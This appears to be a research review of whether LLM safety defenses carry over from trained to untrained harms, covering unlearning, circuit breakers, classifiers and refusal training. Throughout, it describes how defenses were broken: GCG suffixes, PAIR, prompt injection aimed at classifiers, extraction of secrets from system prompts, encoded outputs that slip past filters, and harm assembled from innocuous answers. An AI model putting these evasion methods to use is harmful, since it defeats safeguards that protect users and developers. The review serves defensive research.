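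Some of the resemblance between harmful replies is visible in their text. False identity documents come up in replies about different crimes, so a model that learns not to suggest them for one crime may stop suggesting them for another. Many harmful replies also begin in similar ways, such as by offering to list some steps. Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed these openings after harmful requests but left similar words likely after an ordinary question. Suppressing the openings may be enough to prevent many harmful replies, even if the model could still complete them.

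Method transfer doesn't require this resemblance, because the company trains on every kind of harm that its policy covers.

### The case against transfer

Harmful responses most plausibly resemble one another when the harm depends on a limited body of knowledge. There are only so many ways to build a working bomb, so instructions for it tend to overlap. But someone can invent evidence for a persuasive falsehood about a historical atrocity in endless ways, and unlearning some of them leaves the others available. Zhang and colleagues call this dispersed harm and identified it as a difficulty after examining their own method's failures.

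Bias is a different problem because it may involve no dangerous knowledge. A model that ranks people by nationality uses ordinary facts and skills, and removing those would make it useless for harmless work. Dual-use requests are harder still, since the same answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of building a chemical sprayer, which could be for a garden or an attack. If both users ask in the same words and the same reply would serve both, a defense can only answer both or refuse both, unless it has other information about who is asking.

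Harm can also come from a combination of answers that are each acceptable. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, whose component functions can be benign on their own. A user could request them in separate conversations, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time would find nothing harmful. The attacker must know how the parts fit together, which Glukhov and colleagues concede makes some such attacks impractical. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) raises a similar concern that a model that has unlearned a chemical synthesis route may reconstruct it from the harmless chemistry it retains.

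Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this risk by what an attacker learns, instead of by whether any single reply breaks a rule. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from p to q, the leakage is

q × log(q/p).

With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence in an answer from 10% to 90% gives 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer.

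A defense can cap the leakage by returning blank replies at random. If the most revealing answer leaks 0.5 on average and the cap is 0.05 per answer, the model can reply only 10% of the time. Honest users then lose 90% of the value of those replies. Even so, ten answers could together leak 0.5, or more if the answers depend on one another. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defense with such a cap also limits what honest users can learn when their questions overlap with an attacker's.

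This problem also affects clearly defined targets. On WMDP questions, Glukhov and colleagues found that an attacker who asked only harmless-looking questions learned more about the answers, on average, than one who used the PAIR jailbreak. A defense could block every output on a list of forbidden ones and still let an attacker gather information this way.

### Theoretical limits on judging outputs

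Glukhov and colleagues (2023) also examine whether any filter could reliably judge outputs by their meaning. They contrast rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes, with rules about the text itself, such as a ban on listed slurs. The purple rule is about the text itself.

For computer code, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter could recognize every piece of malware. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that antivirus developers face much the same difficulty in practice.

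The other result concerns codes and applies to replies of limited length. An encrypted description of tax fraud is still a description of tax fraud if the reader can decrypt it. Suppose a model can give only two replies, one harmless and one forbidden, and the user has told it to swap them. The harmless reply now carries the forbidden message. A filter that checks only the reply, without information about which codes the user knows, cannot rule this out. The same reasoning works for any number of replies, so a filter that treats coded and plain messages alike must allow everything or block everything.

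The proof assumes that the model can apply any code it receives. Real models make mistakes when they do this, though tools such as code interpreters help. The proof also assumes that the filter sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyze methods that use internal representations, so the result doesn't rule out a defense such as representation rerouting.

The purple rule avoids the problem because it bans a word, regardless of meaning. A reply that spells the word backwards doesn't break the rule, so the filter is right to let it through. If the rule banned every reference to the color, no filter could enforce it exactly. A ban on bomb instructions has the same problem, since a coded recipe is still a recipe. The theory therefore applies to both bomb-making and hate speech, and is not by itself a reason to expect a defense to do worse on hate speech.

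In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) observe that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize, and interesting only when it isn't. Their example of harm that is hard to recognize is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They prove that for any model there is another, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the original's. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model, assuming that certain cryptographic puzzles exist. Because the proof constructs both the second model and the standard of harm, it shows that undetectable harm is possible, but not that everyday discrimination or fraud would escape a filter.

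These are all worst-case results. They rule out certain perfect defenses but don't predict how often attacks on imperfect ones will succeed.

### What each side predicts

If harmful replies share features that training can act on, a defense trained on some harms should also make attacks seeking other harms less successful, even when they use jailbreaks absent from the training data. It should reduce these attacks' success more than plain refusal training does. Protection should be strongest for held-out harms whose replies have internal representations similar to those of the training examples. A defense could also fail to stop a model from saying "purple" but still withstand an equally strong attacker seeking harmful content.

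If the skeptics are right, defenses should protect less well against propaganda, biased decisions and requests whose harm depends on intent than against requests for step-by-step instructions. Where protection is equally strong, false refusals should rise, because the model would also be blocking legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. Adaptive attackers should find gaps that static attacks miss. An attacker who combines innocuous answers should learn roughly as much from the defended model as from the original, even if the defended model has a perfect benchmark score.

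Some results would fit both views. If the held-out requests closely resemble the training requests, even a skeptic would expect the defense to work on them. If an attack succeeds equally often on trained and held-out harms, enforcement may be weak everywhere. A more informative experiment would test the same defense against the same attacks, using requests for both bomb instructions and propaganda, and check that the judge is equally accurate on both.

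## Experiments on a single forbidden behavior

In 2024, two research teams each tested how reliably a defense could prevent a single forbidden behavior. Kim and colleagues tried to stop a model from saying the word "purple", and Wang and colleagues tried to stop one from helping someone make a bomb. Such studies test enforcement on its own, but they can't show whether a defense would cover any other harm.

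Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Their experiments covered refusal training, training on attack prompts, prompt screening and classifiers. Neither study tested representation rerouting, RMU or latent adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues left circuit breakers to future work.

### The purple experiment

Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", on 17 topics ranging from science to romance, and set aside 285 for the final test. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models: an instruction-tuned Llama (Llama-IT), Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. The attacker had white-box access.

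For preference training, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each question twice, once with the forbidden word and once without. The team used direct preference optimization to make the answers without it more likely. They tried many training settings, threw out models that had begun to produce gibberish, and kept the most robust of the rest. Those models avoided the word on every test question and still gave sensible answers. When asked what red and blue make, one model described a color between the two.

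The team then used GCG to find a suffix that made a model begin its reply with "Purple" on ten training questions. Adding this suffix to the test questions broke the defense. The team next tried adversarial training, adding one of 20 such suffixes to half of the training questions. The retrained models perfectly resisted ten new suffixes optimized against the models from before adversarial training, but suffixes optimized against the retrained models broke them again.

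| Share of test questions on which the model avoided "purple" | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, ordinary questions | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Preference training, ordinary questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference training, optimized suffix | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, new suffixes from the same search | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, re-optimized suffix | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |

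Training made some attacks harder. Against Llama-IT, GCG needed a suffix of 20 tokens and 100 search steps before any defense, 100 tokens and 500 steps after preference training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. Adversarial training did not increase the number of steps needed against Vicuna. The suffix that broke the adversarially trained version took 500 steps, while suffixes for the earlier version had taken 1,000 on average.

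The Llama-2-chat result is weaker evidence than the other two. In its normal chat format, the adversarially trained model never produced the forbidden word. The closest outputs were odd capitalizations such as "PUrPLE", which the team's rule doesn't count. The team broke the defense only by removing the model's chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove the template, but a customer of a hosted chatbot normally can't.

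Defenses that act on the prompt did no better. Kim and colleagues added three of them, one at a time, to the preference-trained models. One paraphrased each prompt, and a second rejected prompts made of improbable text. Both stopped at least 99.6% of the original suffix attacks. The team then wrote instructions that led the paraphraser to leave the suffix unchanged, and padded prompts with ordinary prose to make them look less improbable. Against these new attacks, paraphrasing stopped between 10.2% and 37.5%, and the improbability check stopped between 0% and 24.2%. The third defense, which showed the model examples of refusals, failed immediately on two models and failed on Vicuna once the team re-optimized the suffix.

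### Why a perfect score can hide the forbidden word

Kim and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which samples replies from the model and rewards the good ones. Their reward was error-free, giving 5 to a reply without "purple" and 0 to a reply with it. The resulting models were still less robust than those from preference training.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that may have contributed. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces that reply during training. If a forbidden word appears in one reply in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 replies will contain 0.1 examples on average. As the model improves, bad replies become rarer, which leaves fewer examples to train on.

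Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with a very small model, one prompt, replies of at most two tokens, and a banned list made up mostly of swear words. The replies were short enough for the researchers to calculate the total probability of a banned word exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. It kept falling when they trained a second model to find bad replies for the first to unlearn, and average reward stayed about the same. Preference training learns from a fixed set of pairs, so this result can't fully explain why preference training failed on "purple". But a perfect score on 285 ordinary questions is similarly uninformative about prompts an attacker has searched for.

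### From "purple" to "violet"

An appendix to the purple study reports a small test of whether training against a word carries over to its translation. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted how often the models avoided "violet", the French word for purple. Preference training, which used only English, raised that rate from between 17.5% and 36.5% to between 98.2% and 99.6%.

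This success comes partly from how the team chose the models. When several training settings did equally well in English, they picked the one with the best French score. On the validation questions, one Llama-2-chat version scored 100% in English but 74.9% in French, while the version they kept scored 100% in English and 98.8% in French. A developer who tested only in English would have seen no difference between the two.

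Adversarial training then undid much of the gain. French scores fell to 68.1% for Llama-IT, 73.3% for Llama-2-chat and 24.6% for Vicuna, which had scored 23.9% with no defense. Kim and colleagues conclude that hardening a model against one attack can make it less robust to other changes. Some of the drop could be because the team didn't use French scores to choose the adversarially trained models. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that training against stronger attacks will also widen a defense's coverage.

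### Why output filtering succeeded

When an output filter discards a reply containing "purple", the system can generate another and check that. No prompt can produce a reply that contains "purple" and passes the check, because the check looks only at the reply. This is true even if the attacker has white-box access, and it follows from the filter's definition, so it needs no experiment. Fine-tuning, by contrast, only changes how likely the word is, and a prompt screen has to predict the output from the input.

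The filter slows down replies. If a model avoids the word "purple" in 10.9% of its replies, the filter will need about nine attempts on average to get one it can release. It also has to wait for the whole reply, so the user can't watch the text appear word by word. Fine-tuning still helps because a model that rarely says "purple" rarely needs a second attempt.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran a similar contest on a newer model. They put three secret codes in the hidden instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker wrote ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, reworking whichever prompts had come closest. Four defenses that changed how the instructions were worded or arranged, and one that screened inputs, allowed near-complete leaks after 39 to 277 rounds.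 A test that stopped at 25 rounds would have missed these leaks. An output filter that looked for text from the hidden instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks.

That zero may be an undercount, because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches. A secret that the model spelled out or encoded could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, acknowledge this gap. They also conclude that a model can't be trusted to protect itself. But when they combined all the defenses except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none of those leaks scored high enough to include a secret.

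GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested with only their built-in safeguards, and both revealed all three secrets. GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so the difference could mean that Claude is a better defender or a worse attacker.

A developer protecting a secret wants to keep the model from revealing it in any form, not only as the exact string. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a filter that removed a secret and several encoded versions of it. Attackers could still get the model to convey the secret in a form the filter didn't recognize.

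A word game shows a similar gap between a blocked list and the full rules, with no attacker involved. In Taboo, a player describes a target word without saying it or any of the forbidden words listed on the card. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open-weight models. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 34.0% of cards when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words and on 91.2% when it did. Making those words impossible to generate raised this to as much as 98.5%. In almost all the remaining failures, the model said the target word itself, which wasn't on the blocked list.

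Candussio and colleagues also tried steering Gemma's internal activations away from the forbidden words, without mentioning them in the prompt. Gemma followed the rules on about 56% of cards. Steering acts on representations but involves no training, so this result is weak evidence of how representation rerouting would do on the same task. Instructions can also fail because naming a forbidden word sometimes makes the model more likely to say it, according to *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which uses 2,500 prompts to study requests to avoid a single word.

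### The bomb-defense study

Wang and colleagues wanted to test defenses on a forbidden behavior that looked narrow but that a word filter couldn't block. Their ideal defense would withstand any attack costing up to $2,000 in queries and leave the model's other abilities intact.

The rubric required information that was accurate, detailed enough to act on, and beyond what the attacker's prompt contained. Only devices that kill through pressure or projectiles counted, which ruled out firebombs, poison devices, guns and nuclear weapons.

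The team judged the replies by hand, because a developer could have scored perfectly by using an automated judge as a filter. For some attacks there were too many replies to read, so the team counted alarming words to find the most likely violations and read a sample of those. Several of the reported success rates are therefore minimums.

They used five kinds of attack:

- 321 known bomb-related jailbreaks, taken from existing benchmarks.
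- PAIR, adapted so that the attacking model also tried to get past any classifier.
- Requests about one unusual type of bomb, which the team reworded by hand for each model.
- Prompt injection, which gets the model to format its reply in a way that misleads the classifier reading it.
- Random search, which alters a suffix one token at a time to make a compliant opening, or a classifier's "safe" verdict, more likely.

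Attack success rate doesn't suit a classifier with an adjustable threshold, since a strict enough setting blocks everything. For each attack, Wang and colleagues set the threshold just strict enough to block every successful jailbreak they had found, then measured what share of harmless requests the classifier also blocked. They counted anything above 5% as a failure.

| Defense and measure | Known jailbreaks | PAIR | Unusual bomb | Prompt injection | Random search |
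|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safety-trained models: attack success | 0–6.5% | 0–2.1% | 20–100% | Not applicable | 0–100% (GPT models only) |
| Three adversarially trained models: attack success | 0% | 0% | 10–60% | Not applicable | 0–97% |
| Five existing classifiers: harmless requests blocked | 0% | 0–6.5% | 0.2–96% | 31–100% | 23–100% (four tested) |
| The team's own classifier: harmless requests blocked | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

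Every defense failed against at least one attack. The strongest existing classifier, which used GPT-4o, handled the known jailbreaks, PAIR and the unusual bomb almost perfectly, but prompt injection defeated it completely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the abilities that made it a good judge also made it easier to mislead with instructions.

### Broad training against a narrow target

The three adversarially trained models test whether broad training transfers to a narrow target, which is an unusual direction to test. Wang and colleagues made them by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse up to 3,725 jailbreaks built from HarmBench requests about many kinds of harm. The training data also included harmless requests, some of which closely resembled the attacks.

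The original model gave in to 4.4% of the known bomb jailbreaks and 0.4% of the PAIR attacks, while the retrained models gave in to none. It is unclear whether this protection transferred from training on other harms, because Wang and colleagues describe the training data inconsistently. Their main text includes bomb-making among the trained harms, but their more detailed appendix says the training requests left it out. If the appendix is right, the protection did transfer to a new harm, but not to new kinds of jailbreak. The training data contained jailbreaks much like those in the test, and Wang and colleagues say the good result against PAIR is unsurprising for this reason.

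Random search broke two of the three models, succeeding 97% and 51% of the time. The unusual bomb broke all three. The original model helped in all ten of its graded replies, and the retrained models helped in one, five and six out of ten. These samples are small, so six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The model that failed only once clearly improved on the original, but the evidence for the other two is weaker.

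Scores on the broad benchmark did not reflect this. From the first of these models to the third, attack success on HarmBench fell from 1.7% to 0.39%, while failures on the unusual bomb rose from one in ten to six in ten. The rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a better HarmBench score brought better protection here.

The unusual device is a borderline case of a bomb. The team's rubric includes it because it can kill through pressure, but the rubric excludes firebombs and could reasonably have excluded this device too. All seven safety-trained models gave dangerous help with it at least 20% of the time. Their training had probably never taught them to treat it like other bombs, in which case the failure was partly due to how "bomb" was defined. But the attack also framed its requests unusually, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the framing from that of the device.

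### The transcript classifier

Wang and colleagues then built their own classifier from GPT-4o and a long prompt. It reads the user's request and the model's reply together. A program first puts this conversation in capital letters and encloses it in randomly generated tags, so that text inside it can't easily pass for instructions to the classifier. GPT-4o then answers a checklist of questions, such as whether the user is asking for instructions. A second program blocks the reply if any answer is yes or if GPT-4o's output departs from the expected format.

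An earlier version looked only for replies that met the whole rubric, and it missed replies about the unusual bomb. The final version flags help with individual parts of the task, even when the reply falls well short of a full violation. To enforce a narrow rule, the team had to block more than the rule forbade. This blocked almost none of the harmless requests they tested, but those were general questions, and few were likely to involve explosives. Extending a fraud or hate speech policy in the same way would probably block far more legitimate requests.

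Members of the public made more than 3,000 attempts to break the classifier through a web page, and six worked, including one involving the unusual bomb. The team used these findings to improve the prompt, so the final version's success on that bomb isn't evidence that it can handle unexpected cases. Running random search against the full classifier would have cost too much, so the team tested a cheaper version built on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Later classifier research has also used narrow tests, such as one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) built around ten queries about chemical weapons.

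The classifier still failed on one of the 321 known jailbreaks, a human-written one that got past it every time. The classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict and has no threshold to tighten, so the only way to stop that jailbreak was to refuse everything, which is why the table shows 100%. All five existing classifiers had caught this jailbreak.

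## Experiments that train on some harms and test on others

To measure how well a defense generalizes, researchers train a model on some harms and test it on others. In most of these experiments, the protection extended to harms outside the training data. It seems to extend best to harms that resemble those in the training data, and worst to requests whose harm is implicit or disputed.

### One model for each kind of harm

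Zou and colleagues divided their circuit-breaker training data into six categories of harm and used representation rerouting to train a separate model on each. They tested every model on all six categories, averaging the results across six attacks that included human-written jailbreaks and prefilling.

Each Llama 3 model resisted attacks well in the category it was trained on. Its resistance in the other five depended largely on how similar the training data was to the category being tested. Training on a broad category, "Harmful and Illegal Activities", protected the others better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. The team repeated the experiment on Mistral and described those results as relatively robust to a change of category.

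Some of the broad category's advantage may come from overlap between the training and test data rather than from transfer. Examples of illegal activities in general probably include some that also count as fraud or cybercrime, so the model may have trained on the harms it was later tested on. Zou and colleagues don't describe removing such overlaps. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed them by having a language model label each training example with every category that applied, dropping any example that also belonged to the test category, and checking the rest by hand. It cleaned the test requests in the same way.

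Editing a model's weights directly, instead of retraining it in the usual way, gives similar results. *EVA* (2026) reports that editing Llama 2 for a single HarmBench category also made GCG attacks less successful in other categories. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) edited fewer than 5% of a model's weights to make it refuse one kind of request. Editing Llama 3.1 8B only for crime raised its refusal rate from 84.5% to 100% on HarmBench and from 75.0% to 95.2% on SORRY-Bench, another broad collection of harmful requests. Many requests in such collections are about crimes, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the gain came from other harms.

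### Trained and held-out halves of one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and named the spread of protection the "ripple effect". They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests, using refusal training, preference training, RMU, circuit breakers (representation rerouting) and Safe Unlearning. They then attacked the models with those requests and 100 others from HarmBench. The attacks included ten human-written jailbreaks, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts by repeated selection.

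PAIR was the most successful attack against most of the defended models. The table shows its results on Mistral, where the gaps between trained and held-out requests were widest. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. "Gain kept" is the fall in attack success on held-out requests divided by the fall on trained requests.

| Mistral under PAIR | Success on trained requests | Success on held-out requests | Difference in points (95% range) | Gain kept |
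|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74% | 73% | −1 (−13 to 11) | – |
| Refusal training | 63% | 65% | 2 (−11 to 15) | 73% |
| RMU | 42% | 52% | 10 (−4 to 24) | 66% |
| Safe Unlearning | 17% | 26% | 9 (−2 to 20) | 82% |
| Circuit breaker | 14% | 19% | 5 (−5 to 15) | 90% |

With only 100 requests in each half, chance could account for any one of these gaps. For the circuit breaker, the standard error of the difference is

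√(0.14 × 0.86/100 + 0.19 × 0.81/100) ≈ 0.052,

or about five points, which is as large as the gap itself. But a test this small could also miss a serious loss of protection. If the true success rate were 15% on trained requests, the held-out rate would have to reach about 32% before the test had an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The other attacks suggest that Mistral did lose a little protection on held-out requests. Testing six attacks against each of three defenses (RMU, Safe Unlearning and circuit breakers) gives 18 comparisons between trained and held-out requests. The attack did better on held-out requests in 14 comparisons and worse in one. These comparisons reuse the same requests, so they are weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments.

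The defenses on Llama show less sign of weakening on held-out requests. Attacks succeeded more often on held-out requests than on those used in training in six of 18 comparisons, less often in three, and equally often in nine. Against the circuit breaker, PAIR succeeded on 7% of requests in both halves, although before any defense it had succeeded on 80% of the held-out half and 67% of the training half. The main exception was RMU under AutoDAN, which succeeded on 1% of training requests and 11% of held-out ones.

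Ordinary refusal training did much worse, with PAIR still succeeding on 65% of held-out requests against Mistral and 69% against Llama. PAIR did almost as well on the requests used in training, so the main obstacle was the jailbreak rather than the change of harm. No method used jailbreaks in training, so the methods that suppress harmful replies were also tested on both new attacks and new requests, and they worked far better than refusal training.

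Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Safe Unlearning cut GCG's success rate on held-out requests from 53–65% to 1–5%. They did not report PAIR results for these models, so it's unclear whether the most successful attack on Mistral would also work on them.

### Checking that the model has not simply got worse

A damaged model can look safe because it no longer follows instructions well, including harmful ones. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Eraser* by training Llama 2 to unlearn strings of random tokens. The success rate of one well-known jailbreak fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, though the strings contained nothing harmful. The model's average score on seven general tests also fell, from 63.6% to 61.7%. When they added training that restored the model's general abilities, the jailbreak's success rate returned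 to 19.0%.

In the ripple-effect study, this kind of damage probably does not explain the circuit breaker's results, because neither model lost any accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Damage is harder to rule out for RMU on Mistral, where accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues also measured transfer without using any attack. They calculated the model's perplexity on harmful replies to the held-out requests, which is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives each token. For Mistral, perplexity started at 1.84, or a typical token probability of about 54%. It rose to about 21,500 with the circuit breaker and 763,000 with Safe Unlearning, close to the figures for the trained requests. Some of the increase may reflect writing style, because the same uncensored model wrote the harmful replies to both the trained and held-out requests.

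### Why a random split is an easy test

In the ripple-effect study, Zhang and colleagues randomly split one set of 200 requests in half, so almost any kind of harm in the benchmark would appear in both halves. If ten requests were about one kind of harm, the chance of all ten landing in the held-out half would be less than one in a thousand.

For example, false identity documents came up in replies both to a training request about a minor buying a handgun illegally and to a held-out request about getting a bomb through airport security. This transfer between requests is real, and it is useful to a developer who can't list every crime. But a random split doesn't test transfer to a category left out of training, and the paper's title, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, suggests a wider gap than such a split creates.

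Lu and colleagues tested a smaller change by rewording 139 harmful topics from their training requests in three new ways each. After unlearning, attack success on the reworded requests fell from 44.4% to 6.0% for AutoDAN and from 77.0% to 8.2% for a persuasion-based attack. The model had trained on all these topics, so the result shows only that new wording didn't undo the defense.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports tests of a prompt classifier on whole topics left out of its training. On three of the four omitted topics, the classifier performed about as well as it did after training on all topics. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. A classifier only has to recognize a bad request, which is easier than stopping a model from answering it under attack.

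Copyright was also the exception for *AnchorRep* (2026), a defense that changes a model's internal representations. It lowered attack success by 6.5 points on cybercrime and 8.0 on harassment, but attack success on copyright rose by 0.5. *AnchorRep* attributes this to the model storing memorized text separately from the representations that the defense changes.

Copying protected text is one of the most clearly defined targets in HarmBench because a program can check for it, while identifying harassment takes judgment. If vagueness were the only obstacle to transfer, transfer to copyright should have been easier than transfer to harassment. It probably failed for copyright because a request for song lyrics has little in common with a request for malware or a threatening message. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding about closeness, and it means that a defense can fail to cover even a clearly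 defined harm.

### Where the ripple effect weakened

Zhang and colleagues found that many of PAIR's successful attacks involved dispersed harms, such as a post calling disabled people a burden on the economy. The weakness therefore appeared even in HarmBench's filtered list.

To look for other weak points, they tested the Llama model trained with Safe Unlearning on HarmBench on a second benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, which is the closest to a broad harm policy. They used GCG to attack the model with 15 questions from each of AIR-Bench's 16 categories, 240 in all. GCG had succeeded against this model on only 4% of held-out HarmBench requests.

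The defense also handled two other kinds of request badly. Requests involving subtle or implicit harm, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality, accounted for most of the failures in discrimination, hate and child harm. Many failures in privacy, sexual content, violence and extremism, and operational misuse involved requests whose acceptability depended on context or on the developer's policy, such as a dating script for young adults, which one company might allow and another forbid.

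This is the most direct evidence that transfer weakens on the parts of a policy that require judgment, but it is limited to one model, one defense and one attack. Fifteen questions are also too few to estimate the success rate for a category precisely, since three successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 48%.

Zhang and colleagues describe attacking only the retrained model. The original Llama might have answered many of these questions without any attack, so a high success rate in some category doesn't show how much protection failed to transfer there. Some answers also aren't clearly failures. If the policy permits the dating script, the model was right to write it, and the test's definition of harm is wrong. The researchers say that their study concerns questions a model should not answer, so AIR-Bench's disputed questions are a poor fit for their method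 as well as a hard test of it.

The model had learned from 100 HarmBench requests and had no examples of biased sorting or unsuitable dating advice. A company whose policy covered these cases would train on them. The AIR-Bench result is therefore evidence against held-out transfer, but it doesn't settle whether the method transfers when the training data covers the policy.

### The cost in false refusals

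A defense could protect against unfamiliar harms just by refusing anything that looks suspicious. The next table shows PAIR's success on held-out requests and the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that each model refused.

| Method | Llama: PAIR success | Llama: false refusals | Mistral: PAIR success | Mistral: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 80% | 4.0% | 73% | 2.8% |
| Refusal training | 69% | 4.4% | 65% | 5.6% |
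| RMU | 9% | 11.6% | 52% | 2.0% |
| Circuit breaker | 7% | 5.2% | 19% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 15% | 29.6% | 26% | 7.2% |
| Preference training (small β) | 14% | 35.6% | 25% | 24.4% |

Every method that cut PAIR's success rate below 30% also raised false refusals, as the skeptics would predict, but by very different amounts. Llama with the circuit breaker refused three more safe prompts than the undefended model, while Llama with preference training refused 79 more and was less protected. Blocking unfamiliar harms evidently doesn't require refusing as many harmless requests as preference training did.

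However, these figures may make the circuit breaker look better than it is, because counting refusals could miss harmless questions that get garbled answers. Zou and colleagues looked for garbled text as well as refusal phrases when they measured false refusals. XSTest's prompts are also harmless by design, so these numbers don't measure how the models would treat requests that people disagree about.

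### Transfer between bias and direct harm

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, provide the clearest test of transfer between two quite different harms. They studied models that can answer a question about an image by marking a location, which a robot or another program could act on. Such a model may refuse to answer a harmful question in words, yet mark the target when asked for its location.

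The tests covered three kinds of harm. The first was direct harm, such as a request to find a place in a room where someone could take drugs unnoticed. The second was social bias, tested with questions the model could answer only by relying on a stereotype about the people in the picture. The third was physical danger around robots, such as a request to pick an object that would injure someone if it fell off a conveyor belt. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged whether each response was a refusal.

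The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on direct harm alone, on bias alone, and on both, mixing in harmless examples each time. They never trained it on physical danger. The table shows how often each version refused to mark a location.

| Training | Refusal examples | Direct harm | Social bias | Physical danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| Direct harm only | 70 | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
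| Bias only | 50 | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% |
| Both | 120 | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |

Training on direct harm produced 77% of the improvement on bias that training on bias itself did, and training on bias produced 82% of the improvement on direct harm that training on direct harm did. This suggests that bias is similar enough to other harms for a defense to carry over to it.

Results were less consistent when the test requests involved physical danger. Training on direct harm carried over well, while training on bias helped only a little. A wider training set doesn't always give wider protection. Training on both sets of examples gave a refusal rate of 68.9%, compared with 82.9% for direct harm alone. With 164 test requests, the choice of requests is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though two training runs can differ for other reasons.

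The original model already refused 88.8% of the bias questions and 78.0% of the direct-harm questions when it answered in words. It had presumably learned that these requests were wrong, and only had to learn to refuse them when asked for a location. Training on either harm could have taught it to do so without teaching it anything about the other harm.

Another of the team's experiments supports this reading. They trained a version whose refusal examples were all in words, and it refused at most 3% of location requests for any of the three harms, fewer than the original model did. Refusal carried over less well to a new form of answer than to a new harm.

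The habit can't explain everything, though. Training on direct harm also raised the share of physical danger requests that the model refused in words from 45.7% to 89.0%. The original model often didn't refuse those requests in any form, so here the training seems to have carried over to a harm that the model had handled poorly.

The bias questions were also unusually clear-cut. The picture gave no evidence for choosing one person over another, so any choice was a violation. A real bias policy has to cover loan decisions and job applications, where some evidence exists and people disagree about what is fair to use. This may be why bias transferred well here but caused failures on AIR-Bench. Shayegani and colleagues also used no jailbreaks, so their results show what the model recognizes as harmful but not how well it resists attacks.

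Refusal rates on harmful requests can be misleading on their own. When the team removed the harmless look-alike examples from the training mixture, the model refused at least 99.8% of harmful location requests for each of the three harms, including the one it had never trained on. By that measure alone, this version had the best transfer in the study, but it also refused every harmless location question in the bias test. The two versions trained on a single harm were far more selective, though each still refused 26.3% of the harmless requests on a separate benchmark, up from 15.3% for the original model.

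### Applying one method to different targets

To test whether a method transfers, researchers instead train on each target separately and check whether the method still works. Sheshadri and colleagues did this by applying targeted latent adversarial training to jailbreaks, backdoors and unlearning.

They compared their method, which adds latent attacks to refusal training, with refusal training alone as a defense against jailbreaks on Llama 3. Prefilling succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% with their method. GCG succeeded 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9% of the time, respectively. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after refusal training but was 3.3% with their method. These rates are probably too high, since they estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automated grader reported were mistakes. Their method also lowered Llama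 3's MMLU score by about 2.5 points, while refusal training did not lower it.

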